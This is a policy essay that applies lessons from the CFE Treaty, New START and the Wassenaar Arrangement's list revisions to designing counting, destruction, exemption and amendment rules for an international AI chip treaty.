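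The exception for internal security forces was the easiest to abuse because it depended on who held a vehicle. It did not cover tanks or artillery, so a government could not exempt a tank by giving it to the police. A state that transferred tanks or other major weapons from its army to another organisation also had to notify the other parties by the day the transfer took effect.

### Tanks beyond the Urals

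The treaty's area ended at the Urals, so a tank in Siberia did not count. Moving tanks there after signature would not have helped a state that was over its ceiling, because it had to destroy or convert at least the difference between its ceiling and the holdings it declared at signature. Moving them before signature did reduce that obligation, and states had the 20 months of negotiations in which to do it.

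The Soviet Union had 41,580 tanks in the treaty area in July 1988 and declared 20,694 in November 1990, the day before signing. The *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) says that the Soviet Union moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured combat vehicles and 25,000 pieces of artillery east between January 1989 and signature. About half of the tanks went to units in the eastern Soviet Union and the rest into storage. The moves also reduced the number of Soviet units open to routine inspection from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

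The transfers were legal because nobody had signed the treaty yet, and the Soviet foreign minister had written to Washington about them a month earlier. The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in *The CFE Treaty* (1991), attributed the withdrawals partly to Soviet unilateral cuts and agreements to leave Eastern Europe, and partly to a wish to avoid the treaty's destruction requirements. American officials had told the committee that the Soviet Union would have to destroy some 100,000 items, but the treaty required it to destroy or convert about 23,000.

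The other signatories had little legal leverage, but they could delay ratification. In June 1991 the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 pieces of artillery beyond the Urals by the end of 1995, about a quarter of what it had moved. It also promised not to store the withdrawn weapons in complete sets for military units, because such sets would have made a quick return easier.

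Russia inherited the promise and fell behind schedule. Six weeks before the deadline, a Russian general told the other parties that his country could not afford the work and that weather and neglect had made the weapons useless anyway. The parties gave Russia until 2000 and agreed that Russia would leave the hatches and engine covers of the weathered vehicles open and let visiting experts examine the vehicles before scrapping them.

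### Army units under new names

The Soviet declaration of November 1990 also left out more than 6,000 weapons inside the treaty's area. According to the American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, they belonged to the naval infantry, coastal defence, rocket forces, civil defence, internal security organisations and DOSAAF, a paramilitary training society. The Soviet Union later agreed to count DOSAAF's weapons and the internal security organisations' tanks and artillery, which left almost 5,500 items in dispute.

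| Force | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Result of the 1991 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | capped, with equal cuts elsewhere |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | capped, with equal cuts elsewhere |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | exempt, but capped and limited to personnel carriers |
| Civil defence | 0 | 18 | 0 | counted |

Many of these weapons had recently belonged to the army, which had transferred three divisions to the other services. Moscow argued that naval forces were outside the treaty. The United States had insisted on keeping navies out of the talks, and one American official told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the Soviet General Staff wanted to remind Washington of this. Pentagon officials mostly saw the transfer as "plain old chiseling". The treaty's text supported the other 21 signatories' position,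 because Article III covered every tank on land in the area apart from listed exceptions, which did not include naval ownership.

The two sides settled the dispute on 14 June 1991 without agreeing on what Article III meant. In the *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet Union accepted extra cuts of 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery, the same numbers as in its coastal defence forces and naval infantry. Those units could keep their weapons, but the rest of the Soviet forces in the area had to stay below the Soviet ceilings by the same amount, so the Soviet Union no longer gained anything by transferring a division to the navy.

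The drafters avoided the legal question by referring to weapons "in the Treaty-limited categories", which left open whether the treaty limited them. The Soviet Union was to destroy or convert half of the 933 tanks inside the area. American lawyers noticed that this came to 466.5, and the Soviet negotiators agreed to round up to 467. For the other half, the Soviet Union could withdraw the tanks and destroy the same number beyond the Urals, where foreign inspectors had no right to visit. It had to leave enough visible evidence of the destruction for satellites.

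Under the settlement, all weapons of the limited categories based on land in the area would count "irrespective of assignment" unless a listed exception applied. The American analysis describes this general rule as probably the most important sentence in the settlement. It also brought the 18 civil defence vehicles into the count.

Verification was weaker than the counting rule because the naval units were open only to challenge inspections, which the host could refuse. Soviet negotiators accepted that systematic refusal would break their promise of effective verification, but reserved the right to refuse in exceptional cases.

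### How to destroy a tank

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) sets out how weapons left the count. A state had to bring each tank to a declared site as a complete assembly of hull, turret and main gun, including the gun's breech and mountings. Without this rule, it could have scrapped empty hulls and kept the turrets as spares. The state could keep the engine, sights and other parts.

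An owner who chose to cut up a tank had to:

1. remove the equipment that operated its weapons, and lift off the turret;
2. weld the breech shut in at least two places, or cut through the ring that holds it;
3. cut the gun tube no more than 100 millimetres from the breech;
4. cut away one of the pivots that hold the gun, along with its mount in the turret;
5. cut two large pieces from the rim of the opening where the turret sits;
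6. cut out the parts of the hull sides through which the engine drives the tracks.

A factory can replace a gun, so the last two steps also ruin the hull. The owner could instead use explosives, crush the hull and turret until each was at least 20 per cent narrower, or drop a wrecking ball on the hull until it cracked in three places. For aircraft, the owner had to cut the fuselage into three pieces at points other than the assembly joints, because a mechanic could bolt the pieces back together at a joint.

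A weapon stayed in the count until its owner had finished the reduction procedure and notified the other parties. Inspectors could watch the procedure, and the host could not refuse them. Each state had to complete a quarter of its reductions within 16 months of the treaty taking effect, 60 per cent within 28 months and all of them within 40.

The protocol also allowed less destructive methods, each with a quota. A state could convert tanks for 14 civilian uses, including as bulldozers, fire engines and cranes. It first had to destroy the gun and cut away much of the armour on top of the hull, and the armed forces could not use the converted vehicles. The quota was 5.7 per cent of the state's tank ceiling (but no more than 750 tanks) or 150 tanks, whichever was greater. Up to 1 per cent could go on static display, with the engine removed or the engine compartment filled with concrete, and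 up to 2.5 per cent could become targets on firing ranges. A state could also deduct tanks lost in accidents, up to 1.5 per cent, if it reported each accident within seven days and sent evidence within 90 days. With a ceiling of 13,150 tanks, the Soviet Union could have removed about 1,400 in these four ways.

### Trainer aircraft and helicopters

A two-seat training version of a fighter can often carry weapons, so the treaty counted it as a combat aircraft. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification* (1990) let states remove only listed models from the count, and only after completely disarming them and having their unarmed status certified. The list stopped a government from declaring its newest fighters to be trainers.

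The rule for helicopters depended on what they were designed to do. A specialised attack helicopter, such as the American Apache or most versions of the Soviet Mi-24, is built mainly to fire guided weapons. Its owner could remove it from the count only by destroying it, displaying it or using it for ground instruction. The owner of a multi-purpose attack helicopter could also strip its guided-weapon equipment and reclassify it as a support helicopter. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee acknowledged that the negotiators had drawn the categories so that every country could convert enough helicopters to avoid destroying any.

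### Trident tubes and B-52 bombers

Under START I, converted American submarines still counted as if they carried a full load of nuclear missiles. New START's requirements for conversion and elimination were "far less demanding", according to the Congressional Research Service, and gave the United States and Russia more freedom in choosing how to reduce their forces.

The United States used that freedom in two ways. It disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 tubes in all, by removing the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolting covers in place. It also converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons by removing equipment needed to launch nuclear ones. When the treaty's limits took effect in February 2018, the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, the maximum allowed. The total would have been 897 if those 97 tubes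 and bombers had still counted. Russia's foreign ministry replied that it could not confirm that the altered tubes and bombers were incapable of nuclear use, and Russian officials said that the United States could restore them.

American officials answered that they had followed the treaty, which did not require conversion to be irreversible. Their legal case seems stronger, but the Russian worry was reasonable, since a crew can refit a gas generator. The treaty required the owner to make a launcher incapable of firing ballistic missiles but set no minimum time for restoring it. The governments extended New START in 2021 with the dispute unresolved. The dispute was easier to contain because submarines are few, return to known ports and were open to inspection, and restoring 56 tubes would have taken many port visits.

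### Military and exported chips

A chip treaty would face the Soviet argument about assignment early, because governments would want to keep foreign inspectors out of military data centres. The consolidation article in the draft by Scher and colleagues covers all chip clusters above its limit within a party's jurisdiction and has no military exception. If it had one, a government could exempt a company's data centre by reassigning it to the defence ministry without moving any chips.

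The 1991 settlement offers a compromise for a treaty that caps total computing power. A country could keep 50,000 H100-equivalents in closed military sites if it lowered its ceiling for everything else by 50,000. But a treaty that also bans large training runs could not rely on this because, on the draft's assumptions about training speed, 50,000 unmonitored H100s would reach its banned level of 10²⁴ operations in under six hours. The formula for the Strategic Rocket Forces would be safer. Armed forces could keep a fixed number of weak chips outside inspection, but no stronger ones, and even the weak chips would need a low limit at each site.

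Exporting chips to a non-member resembles the move beyond the Urals. If only some countries joined, their companies could ship chips to a non-member and use them remotely. The draft tries to prevent this by denying chips to non-members altogether. Members must give its technical body at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, at home or abroad, and wait for approval. Inspectors may observe the move, and the sender and receiver must coordinate with the body on routing, custody and receipt. The rule needs a minimum size. The draft's definition of AI chips may include repurposed hardware, so the rule, taken literally, could apply to a shop selling one graphics card.

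None of this helps with chips that leave before the treaty exists. Negotiators could remove much of the incentive to remove chips early by setting a baseline date before the talks begin and requiring each country to account for the chips it held on that date. The Soviet Union would have gained far less from its withdrawals under such a rule. Chip manufacturers' sales records would make the baseline easier to establish than it was for tanks, though resales and smuggling would leave gaps.

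### Broken and stored chips

Under the draft, broken, defective, surplus and decommissioned chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction. Owners may destroy them only under oversight and by approved methods. Nobody may salvage or resell parts without permission, whereas a tank's owner could keep the engine. This restriction is sensible, because repairers can move good memory or a working processor to another board, and workshops in China already repair Nvidia chips that American rules bar from sale there.

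The rule would create a lot of work. If 5 per cent of the chips in a data centre with 100,000 H100s failed each year, the operator would have 5,000 broken chips a year, more than 300 times the number that the draft lets anyone keep undeclared. If the treaty copied the CFE Treaty's 1 per cent limit on equipment awaiting disposal, the operator would have to arrange a certified destruction about every ten weeks. A large operator could manage this if inspectors were already at the site. For a university with 20 chips and one failure, posting the broken chip to a certified centre would be cheaper than an inspector's visit.

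Destroying a chip is much easier than destroying a tank, because a logic die that has been sawn through cannot be repaired. Proving which chip was destroyed is harder. A tank hull is difficult to fake, but chip factories produce many defective dies, and an owner could package one, print a false serial number on it and present it in place of a working H100. Inspectors could read a working chip's identity electronically before cutting it, but this may not be possible with a broken chip.

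The treaty would therefore need to track defective dies as well as good ones. If the foundry reported every die and inspectors kept the fragments of the ones it scrapped, an owner would have no spare dies to present. The draft's register of chip clusters already includes serial numbers where available, but it would also have to record the numbers on the dies themselves.

Chips in storage should still count. Under the draft, 17 H100s exceed the limit even if nobody has connected them. The CFE Treaty's storage sites would be a useful model for larger stocks. Each site had a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high with at most three gates, and a state had to give 42 days' notice before removing weapons, apart from a small allowance for repairs. An owner with more chips than it may operate could seal the extra ones in such a site and keep the option of selling them later.

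### Firmware limits and physical destruction

Owners would prefer to disable chips rather than destroy them, since destroying 10,000 H100s would cost over $300 million at 2025 prices. Whether a cheaper method should remove a chip from the count depends on how quickly the owner could undo it and whether inspectors would notice.

| Method | What an inspector could see | How the owner could undo it |
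|---|---|---|
| Speed limit in firmware or a driver | nothing on the chip | install different software |
| Circuits disabled with fuses at the factory | nothing without a trusted test | no publicly known method for the H20 |
| Board without fast links between chips | missing connectors | move the chip to another board |
| Sealed storage | seals, fence and records | break the seals |
| Cut through the logic die | the pieces | impossible |

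A firmware limit (one set by the software built into the chip) should not remove a chip from the count. It is weaker than the American work on Trident tubes, because an owner could undo it on thousands of chips in an afternoon without any visible change. Factory fuses are stronger, but inspectors would have to trust the manufacturer's account of them. Chips limited by either method could still count in full, and their owners could receive a smaller benefit, such as fewer inspections.

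Better security could change this. Scher and colleagues think current chips have too little built-in protection for governments to monitor them remotely. They cite an estimate that developers would need two to five years to build controls that could withstand a capable state that feared getting caught, though weaker versions might be ready within months. They think engineers could fit such controls to existing chips in one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips. A chip that could run only with a code from both sides would resemble a tank in a storage site, and the treaty could treat it the same way.

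The helicopter rule suggests distinguishing chips by their main use. Nvidia designed the H100 mainly for data centres, as Hughes Helicopters designed the Apache mainly to fire guided weapons, so disabling some of the H100's circuits should not be enough to remove it from the count. A gaming card without high-bandwidth memory has another main use, and the treaty could exempt it once its owner made a physical change suited to that use. This would give chipmakers a reason to build the difference into the hardware.

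### Exclusions that a chip treaty could not avoid

Some exclusions are necessary because chips have to be made, moved and thrown away. A foundry always has unfinished wafers, so a chip treaty would need an exclusion for manufacture. That exclusion should end when a wafer leaves the foundry, because finished chips in a factory can already do useful work. Server makers test whole racks before delivery. If a factory networked 100 racks of 72 Blackwell chips each (about 18,200 H100-equivalents), they could reach 10²⁴ operations in roughly 15 hours on the draft's assumptions. The treaty would therefore need to limit how long factory tests last and ban linking racks during them.

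Chips in transit also need a rule. Seven days would be enough for most air freight but not for sea freight or a customs delay. It would be simpler to keep a chip in the sender's total until the receiver confirms its arrival, so that no chip goes uncounted. Chips awaiting disposal need somewhere to be stored but no exemption, because the draft counts them until they are destroyed.

Chipmakers must also be able to test new designs, but the CFE Treaty's exemption for weapons used "exclusively for the purposes of research and development" would be far too broad here. An AI company could claim it for the cluster on which it trains its next model. An exemption for chips would have to cover only tests of the chips themselves, with a maximum number of samples for each design.

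Museums would not need an exception, since a few old chips on display would fall below any likely limit. Exported chips would not need one either if the sender kept counting them until delivery. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably demand an exemption as a condition of joining, so negotiators should expect to bargain over its size.

Any remaining exclusions should be capped in absolute numbers. The CFE Treaty let a state exclude items awaiting disposal from its count, up to 1 per cent of its holdings or 250 items, whichever was greater. A percentage was safe enough for tanks, but under a 1 per cent rule a country with ten million H100-equivalents could keep 100,000 outside the count. If connected, those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours.

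## How the Wassenaar control lists are revised

Any threshold or list of chips in a treaty would go out of date, so the parties would need a procedure for changing it. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have revised their list of dual-use goods (civilian goods that also have military uses) by agreement almost every year since 1996. They have had to redefine its entry for fast computers as hardware changed.

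### From proposal to law

A revision starts when a member government proposes, early in the year, to add an item, delete one or change a number. The Experts Group, made up of technical specialists from member governments, reviews the proposals in Vienna during the spring and autumn. The members then decide on the package by consensus at a plenary meeting, usually in December, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

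The 2025 plenary ended on 4 December, and the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025) records that the new lists were published the next day. But the lists have no legal force until each government writes them into its own law, which takes much longer.

| Plenary | Where its changes became law | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | United States (computers) | 24 April 2006 | over 4 months |
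| December 2016 | United States | 15 August 2017 | 8 months |
| December 2024 | European Union | 15 November 2025 | 11 months |
| December 2025 | European Union | 20 November 2026 | over 11 months |

The American dates come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017). The European Union takes longer partly because it combines changes from several arrangements in one law. According to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), that year's update also included lists of missile and nuclear goods from March and July 2024. The Commission signed the update on 8 September, the date given in the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025), and published it on 14 November. The European Parliament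 and the member governments have two months to object to such an act, but the Commission had already taken nine months before that period began.

A proposal from the spring of 2025 therefore became European law about 20 months later. Meanwhile the members' laws differ, so the same product can need a licence in one country and not in another. Each government also decides for itself whether to grant a licence, and the arrangement cannot approve or refuse a sale.

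### Three levels of sensitivity

Members sort dual-use goods into three levels. All are on the basic list, some are also on the Sensitive List, and a few of those are on the Very Sensitive List. The *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) marks the levels with codes in the margin.

The level determines how much members tell one another. For basic items, each member reports in aggregate, twice a year, the licences it has refused for exports to non-members. For Sensitive items, it reports each refusal separately within 60 days and also gives totals for the licences it has granted. A member that approves a sale must tell the others if one of them refused essentially the same sale in the previous three years. For Very Sensitive items, members promise extra vigilance.

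The notices make it harder for a buyer to try one supplier country after another until one approves the sale. A chip agreement could use the same system, with quick notices for H100s and half-yearly totals for weaker chips. Such a system wouldn't do much while one country's companies design most of the chips, but it would become more useful as more countries made them.

In 2005 the members set different limits for computers and for the related software and technology. A computer needed a licence above 0.75 on the new scale, but the basic limit for software and technology was 0.04, and the Sensitive limit for the software and technology to develop or produce computers was 0.1. A buyer gains more from being able to build computers than from owning one, so it makes sense to control the software and technology at a lower speed.

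### Composite theoretical performance

Until 2006, export officials measured computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They calculated it in three steps:

1. Find the peak rate of each arithmetic unit, R.
2. Multiply R by a factor for the length of the numbers: L = 1/3 + (bits ÷ 96).
3. Add up the units, from the fastest to the slowest, giving full credit only to the first.

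The factor L is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 5/12 for 8-bit numbers. A processor that could do two 32-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation therefore scored a third higher on 32-bit work than on 64-bit work.

In the third step, each processor after the first counted at 75 per cent if the processors shared memory, so four processors of 1,000 MTOPS each scored 3,250. If they did not share memory, each processor after the first counted at 75 per cent up to the 32nd, 60 per cent up to the 64th, 45 per cent up to the 256th and 30 per cent after that. A cluster of 300 equal processors therefore counted as about 143. Links slower than 20 megabytes a second could reduce these percentages further. An H100's links are 45,000 times as fast as that, so this condition would make no difference today.

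Computers quickly exceeded the limits. In 1998, American exporters had to notify their government before selling computers faster than 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China and Russia. By 2002, the threshold was 190,000 MTOPS.

CTP was also failing as a measure. Makers of ordinary processors had added instructions that handle many short numbers at once, for video and sound. These raised a processor's CTP but did little for the scientific calculations that worried governments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, CTP could overstate a system's scientific capability by as much as a factor of two as a result. CTP also did not distinguish clusters of cheap processors from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. Vector machines were better at some of the most sensitive military calculations, and few companies could make them.

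### Adjusted peak performance

In 2004 the US Departments of Defense and Energy tested computers against the government's own needs, and the next April the United States proposed a new formula to the other members. They accepted it that December. Adjusted peak performance (APP) counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

R is a processor's peak rate, in trillions of 64-bit floating-point additions and multiplications a second. W is a weight of 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT).

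A computer with vector processors that could perform a trillion such operations a second scored 0.9 WT and needed a licence, because the limit was 0.75. A computer with ordinary processors and the same speed scored 0.3 and did not need one. An ordinary machine reached the limit at 2.5 trillion operations a second, compared with about 0.83 trillion for a vector machine. The bureau described the lower weight as a rough approximation of how the two kinds compared over a range of applications. The weights therefore included a judgement about what the machines were good for, unlike TPP, the measure in the current chip rules.

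Officials chose the limit of 0.75 WT partly because Chinese engineers had already built clusters with about that performance from parts anyone could buy. To convert each minor limit, the Americans looked for a chip whose CTP equalled the old limit, worked out its APP and rounded up. The lowest limit, 6 MTOPS, was roughly the speed of a 1980s Intel 386 processor and became 0.00001 WT.

The members then kept raising the main limit, to 1.5 WT by 2011, 3 by 2012, 8 by 2014, 12.5 by 2015, 29 by 2018 and 70 by the early 2020s, more than 90 times the original figure. Since the formula stayed the same, they only had to agree on a new number each time. Relaxing a limit is also easier to agree on than adding a control, because it puts no new burden on exporters.

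### Why 64-bit speed says little about AI chips

Simulations of explosions or of airflow over a wing usually need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate rounding much better, so designers of AI chips devote most of the silicon to 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. Under CTP, an 8-bit operation counted as five-twelfths of a 64-bit one. It counts as an eighth under TPP and is not counted under APP.

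| Chip | 64-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | APP at the weight of 0.3 (WT) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI325X | about 82 | about 25 | about 20,900 |
| Nvidia H100 | about 34 | about 10 | 15,824 |
| Nvidia A100 | about 10 | about 3 | 4,992 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | about 1.3 | about 0.4 | about 5,285 |
| Google TPU (Ironwood) | no 64-bit units | 0 | about 36,900 |

Google's chip has the highest TPP in the table and no APP. All five chips are below the APP limit of 70 WT. If regulators treated graphics processors as vector processors, the Nvidia and AMD chips' APP scores would triple, and only the AMD chip would exceed the limit.

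The computer entry covers some AI machines. A server with eight H100s, counted together, scores about 82 WT even at the lower weight. But that score comes from 64-bit units, which AI developers hardly use. A manufacturer could leave them out, as Google did with its TPUs, and keep nearly all its AI customers. This is probably why the American government wrote a new entry for AI chips in 2022 instead of lowering the APP limit. A lower limit would have restricted weather centres and engineering firms but still missed TPUs.

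The choice made in 2005 was reasonable for its purpose, since governments then worried mainly about nuclear weapons design and other scientific computing. Since 1999, people had also suggested counting processors or including memory or link speed in the formula. The bureau thought these measures would be hard to define or would require companies to disclose more confidential data. It later used link speed in its 2022 chip rule and memory bandwidth in its 2026 rule. If AI developers move to different kinds of arithmetic, TPP could stop being a useful measure, as APP did, so a treaty should let its parties replace the formula as well as the threshold.

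### What happened when Russia blocked consensus

In December 2021, two months before Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia and the other members agreed to control software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors the gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel that carries it, so manufacturers can make them smaller without losing control of the current.

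The arrangement's own statements since then do not mention a deadlock. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reports only that "work progressed" on the lists, and the statements for 2023 and 2024 describe the lists as "updated and improved". In *General Debate Statement* (2026), Molnár, the head of the secretariat, told a conference on the arms trade that members update the lists every year and that non-members use them too.

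Members negotiate in private, so the public evidence of a Russian veto is second-hand. National Law Review notes that the European Commission's white paper of January 2024 cited reports that Russia was blocking controls on emerging technology, and WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) relays the same account from the European Parliament's researchers. Several governments later adopted very similar controls on quantum computers and advanced transistors at about the same time, but outside the arrangement, which is consistent with that account.

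Some Wassenaar members had acted early. In 2023 the Netherlands and Spain had national lists that included chipmaking equipment and quantum computers, according to VATupdate's *Trade controls the European Commission publishes a summary of national control lists* (2023). Britain's controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology took effect in April 2024, and Canada followed that summer. In September 2024 the United States imposed controls on quantum computers, equipment for making advanced chips, and technology for producing chips with gate-all-around transistors.

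The American rule lets exporters ship many of these items without a licence to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. This gave governments a reason to copy the American text even though no agreement required it.

The definition of a quantum computer in these controls is a useful model for chip rules. The American limit depends on both the number of qubits, the units that such a machine calculates with, and their error rate, because a few accurate qubits can be worth more than many poor ones. A machine with 34 qubits is controlled only if errors in its basic two-qubit operation are rarer than about one in 10,000. For a machine with 100 qubits the threshold is one in 1,000, and a machine with 2,000 is controlled at any error rate. Chip rules could use a similar sliding scale for speed and memory, so that cutting one would lower the limit on the other.

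### The European Union's own entries

Under European law, the Commission could add items to the common list only if they followed from the member states' international commitments, so a Russian veto in Vienna also kept items off the European list. A member state could still publish a national list, which other member states could use to require licences for their own exports. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) names Spain, the Netherlands and Finland as contributors to the latest compilation of these lists.

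On 23 May 2025 the EU member states declared that they had accepted commitments to control further items, though the Wassenaar Arrangement as a whole had not agreed to them. That gave the European Commission a legal basis to add the items itself, in a new "500 series" of entries. The member states made another set of commitments on 15 April 2026.

The 2025 entries covered chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more, compared with 4,800 in the American rules. The A100, with a TPP of 4,992, fell between the two thresholds. From 20 November 2026 the European list also covers data-centre chips with a TPP from 1,600 to just under 6,000 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The A100's density is about 6.0, so it now falls under the European list as well. The H20 is not covered because its density is 2.9, below the threshold.

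Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual use export control lists* (2025) reports that Britain changed its own list on 16 December 2025. Governments that act in parallel avoid a veto, but their lists can diverge. The EU, for example, dropped its general control on technology for quantum computers in its 2026 update but kept controls on technology for their main components. No procedure requires the other governments to follow the change or discuss it first.

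### The latest results

At the 2025 plenary, members changed the entries for seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, as well as those for lasers and cameras. They also removed underwater vision and lighting systems, which they decided no longer had military significance. They announced no new controls on AI chips or quantum computers.

Many of the Wassenaar changes in the EU's 2026 update, which also includes changes from other arrangements, relaxed the rules. The general power limit for one common type of industrial laser rose from 1 to 2 kilowatts, and the limit for rechargeable battery cells from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. Some rules became stricter, including one on machines that make DNA, but that one came from the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological goods. So members can still reach consensus, mostly to remove controls that none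 of them wants any more. Russia has little reason to block a change that lets everybody, including its own buyers, trade more freely.

South Korea took over the chair for 2026, and the next plenary was due in Vienna that December. Members have published no results for 2026 yet, so the December 2025 lists are the latest.

### Three ways to change a chip list

A chip agreement could change its list by consensus, as the Wassenaar members do, or leave the list to one powerful state, as the world largely does now with American chip rules. A third option is the 30-day emergency power in the draft superintelligence agreement by Scher and colleagues. The director-general, who heads the technical body, would make the change, and the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, would decide whether to keep it.

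| | Consensus of 42 states | One state's decree | Superintelligence draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before a change takes effect | a year or more | none, if officials send a letter | none for the first 30 days |
| Who has to consent | every member | one government | the United States and China after 30 days |
| Who can freeze the list | any member | nobody outside that government | the United States or China |
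| Likely form of abuse | a veto for unrelated reasons | changes for commercial or diplomatic advantage | emergency changes with lasting effects |

#### Consensus

Consensus is the slowest method of revising a control list. Even the new computer formula, which no member had a strong reason to oppose, took a year to go from a US proposal to US law. A chip list revised on that schedule would always lag Nvidia's products by at least one release.

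The Wassenaar process has the best claim to legitimacy because every member has agreed to every entry. That is one reason governments outside the arrangement copy its lists. But China is not a member, so it would not have consented to a Wassenaar chip list any more than it has to an American rule.

The main weakness is that any member can veto a change. Consensus worked while the members had a common enemy or at least a common interest. A frozen list also gradually covers more ordinary products, because they get faster while its hardware limits stay the same. If nobody had raised the APP limit after 2005, a good desktop computer would eventually have needed an export licence.

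#### One state's decree

A single government can change its export controls faster than a committee can, but it can also reverse them just as quickly. The United States opened a route for exporting the much stronger H200 about nine months after it restricted the H20.

In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) say it is unclear whether American officials want the controls to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or only shape the conditions under which it grows. They also report that the chips must pass through a US laboratory on the way to China, which lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff. A treaty partner could hardly accept a definition that the other side can loosen when it needs revenue or a trade deal.

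A rule issued by one state also binds only those the state can reach, and others respond. According to Tang and Tran, Beijing has approved some foreign chips only on condition that the buyers also purchase a minimum number of Chinese ones. No other state can block changes to an American rule, so the risk lies entirely in how Washington uses its power to change it. In a treaty, such control by one state would be a serious defect, because the other parties would have no say in what they had promised.

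#### The superintelligence draft

The draft would let the rules be changed as quickly as by decree, without giving the power to change them to a government that sells chips. Scher and colleagues want few parties involved in changes because they expect the rules to need frequent adjustment. The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others with significant power or a strong position in AI.

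That arrangement is weak on legitimacy because dozens of other countries would have to obey thresholds that two rivals had chosen. Some of those countries, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, make equipment or memory that the chip industry can't do without, and they could refuse to join, which would hurt the agreement more than a slow procedure would. Giving each major supplier a seat would help, but each new seat with a veto would bring the council closer to the problem Wassenaar has, where any one member can block a change.

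Only two states could block a change, instead of 42, but those two have the most at stake. If China thought a new limit favoured American chips, it could let the change lapse. A fixed limit on training also grows weaker as algorithms improve, whereas a frozen export list grows stricter. A party that wanted a looser agreement would only have to keep refusing to update it.

The emergency power should cover only stricter limits, because the effects of a looser limit could outlast the 30 days. If the director-general raised the ceiling on training from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations for 30 days, then on the draft's assumptions about training speed, a company with about 3,900 H100s could finish a 10²⁵-operation run before the change lapsed and would still have the model afterwards.

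Stricter limits also have drawbacks. An owner might pay to move chips into a declared facility and then learn a month later that the council had rejected the change. If the director-general could issue the same order again as soon as it lapsed, the council's vote would have little effect. The agreement could forbid reissuing an order without new evidence and require compensation for owners whose moves turned out to be unnecessary.

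#### Routine entries and new limits

Wassenaar uses the same procedure for a small correction as for a new control, but a chip treaty could treat them differently. When a company releases a new chip, the technical body could calculate its rating from the agreed formula and add it to the list the same day. A party could challenge the arithmetic or the test results, but the chip would stay on the list during the challenge. This approach borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention, where a change to the schedules can pass if nobody objects, and goes further by putting the burden on the objector.

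Changing the formula or the limit on undeclared clusters is a political decision, so the states would probably insist on approving any change themselves. Without routine entries to decide, their representatives would have far fewer questions to settle, and a state that wanted to keep a particular chip off the list would have to openly oppose the formula.
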